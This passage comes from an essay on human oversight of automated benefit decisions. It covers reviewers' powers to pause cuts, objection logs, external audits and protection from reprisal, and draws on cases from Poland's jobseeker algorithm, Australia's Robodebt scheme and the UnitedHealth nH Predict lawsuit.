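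It is then fair to hold the reviewer responsible for what she signs, because she has told anyone who relies on her signature that the payment is correct, and she was free to refuse. If her colleague signs after reading her objection, the colleague takes on that responsibility instead.

### A log of requests and answers

Although a log does not change any payment on the day, it lets the office calculate acceptance rates and lets someone notice that nine requests this month concern employers with new names. It also gives the reviewer proof that she objected, which Theodore Urban lacked when his chief executive denied receiving his memo.

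A log is easy to keep, but it contains sensitive details about claimants and can embarrass the office. Managers who expect a claimant's lawyer to read it may ask reviewers to raise problems by telephone instead. They may also edit entries or record a refusal as "resolved". Reviewers should therefore have access to their own entries, and an auditor outside the office should hold a copy that managers cannot change.

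TechDispatch recommends regular external audits of the people in an oversight process as well as the software. It describes an audit of a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed the software in 95% of cases. That figure alone does not show whether the officers deferred to the software or agreed with it, just as a high refusal rate does not show whether a manager reads requests.

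Airport security has a method that could help tell the difference. Software called Threat Image Projection inserts fake weapon images into X-ray scans at unpredictable moments and records whether the screener notices. An auditor could similarly send managers a few invented requests, some plainly right and some plainly wrong. A manager who refused them all would probably not be reading them.

The log gives the reviewer records to consult, so it is fair to ask her for an explanation. The log matters more for the office. After nine entries about the same fault, its managers can hardly plead ignorance even if none of them opened the log, since they could easily have done so.

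### Protection from reprisal

None of these arrangements works if the reviewer loses her job for using them. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could override it, but TechDispatch reports that some local managers discouraged or forbade this because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent welfare recipients automated debt notices, performance targets rewarded staff for the number of notices they issued, and many staff processed them without a proper review.

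A lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth concerns similar pressure. Its subsidiary naviHealth uses the tool nH Predict to estimate how long patients will need care after leaving hospital, by comparing them with past patients. Patients and the estates of deceased patients allege in the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) that the company used the tool in place of doctors to refuse care. They also allege that it set a target of keeping nursing-facility stays within 1% of the predicted length, and disciplined and dismissed employees who deviated. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to the average stay instead, staff who let one patient stay longer than predicted would have to send another home sooner.

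UnitedHealth disputes this. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the tool helps plan care, and people decide what the insurance covers. About 2,000 care coordinators, including nurses and physical therapists, may approve care but not deny it. If they cannot tell whether care is medically necessary, they refer the case to one of about 122 doctors. In September 2026, UnitedHealth Group denied the allegations about the target and the dismissals in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026).

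No court has decided which account is true. The judge dismissed several claims but let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. Both depend on whether UnitedHealth kept to its statement that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide claims. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires the company to hand over records, going back to November 2017, of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined care coordinators and the doctors who make recommendations. The company must also produce documents about how its internal AI Review Board oversaw nH Predict.

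The plaintiffs also want to represent other patients, but by early September the court had not certified a class action. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026), issued in May, set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for requesting certification and an expected trial-ready date of around 6 December 2027. Those dates may have changed, because in September the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota directed the parties to propose extensions (*Scheduling Order*, 2026).

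UnitedHealth says its coordinators can decide alone in a patient's favour but not against the patient, an unusual power that the benefits office might copy. The alleged target would make that power almost useless, because a coordinator who used it often would risk being fired. The records on pay and discipline matter because they may show what happened to coordinators who used the power, whereas job descriptions show only what coordinators are allowed to do.

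A rule against dismissing reviewers for objecting is easy to evade. A manager can give worse shifts to a reviewer who objects often, or set a target for agreeing with the system without mentioning objections. The office should judge reviewers by having an independent person check a sample of their files, not by counting how often they disagree with the system. This protection makes it harder to dismiss a careless reviewer who claims that the office is punishing her for objecting, but the sample would also help settle that dispute.

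Protection also removes a good excuse for staying silent, because a reviewer who knows she can safely object doesn't have to fear losing her salary for pausing the man's cut.

### What would have happened to the man

The arrangements can work together, so that each covers a weakness in another. The man's case might then have gone as follows.

| Day | What happens | Who answers for a failure |
|---|---|---|
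| 1 | The reviewer explains the mistake about the employer's name, and her request pauses the cut | The reviewer, if she overlooks an obvious error or writes an unclear request |
| 2 to 7 | A manager must restore the payment for good or refuse with reasons | The manager, for silence or a careless refusal |
| 8 | If the manager has not replied, the software sends the request to the named officer | Whoever set up the software, if the request goes nowhere |
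| 8 to 10 | The officer decides the man's case and considers stopping similar cuts | The officer |
| After a refusal | The man gets a letter without the reviewer's signature, with her objection and the way to appeal | The office, if nobody hears his appeal in time |

If the office could make only one of these changes, the pause would help the man most, because he could keep paying his rent while the staff argued. The reviewer should also be protected from reprisal, or they might be afraid to use the pause. The head of the office remains responsible for the whole arrangement, including whether the reviewer has more than 72 seconds to read each file.

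The officer might still wrongly refuse. The man would then lose his payment because of a decision by a named person who had read the objection, and he could use that person's reasons in his appeal.
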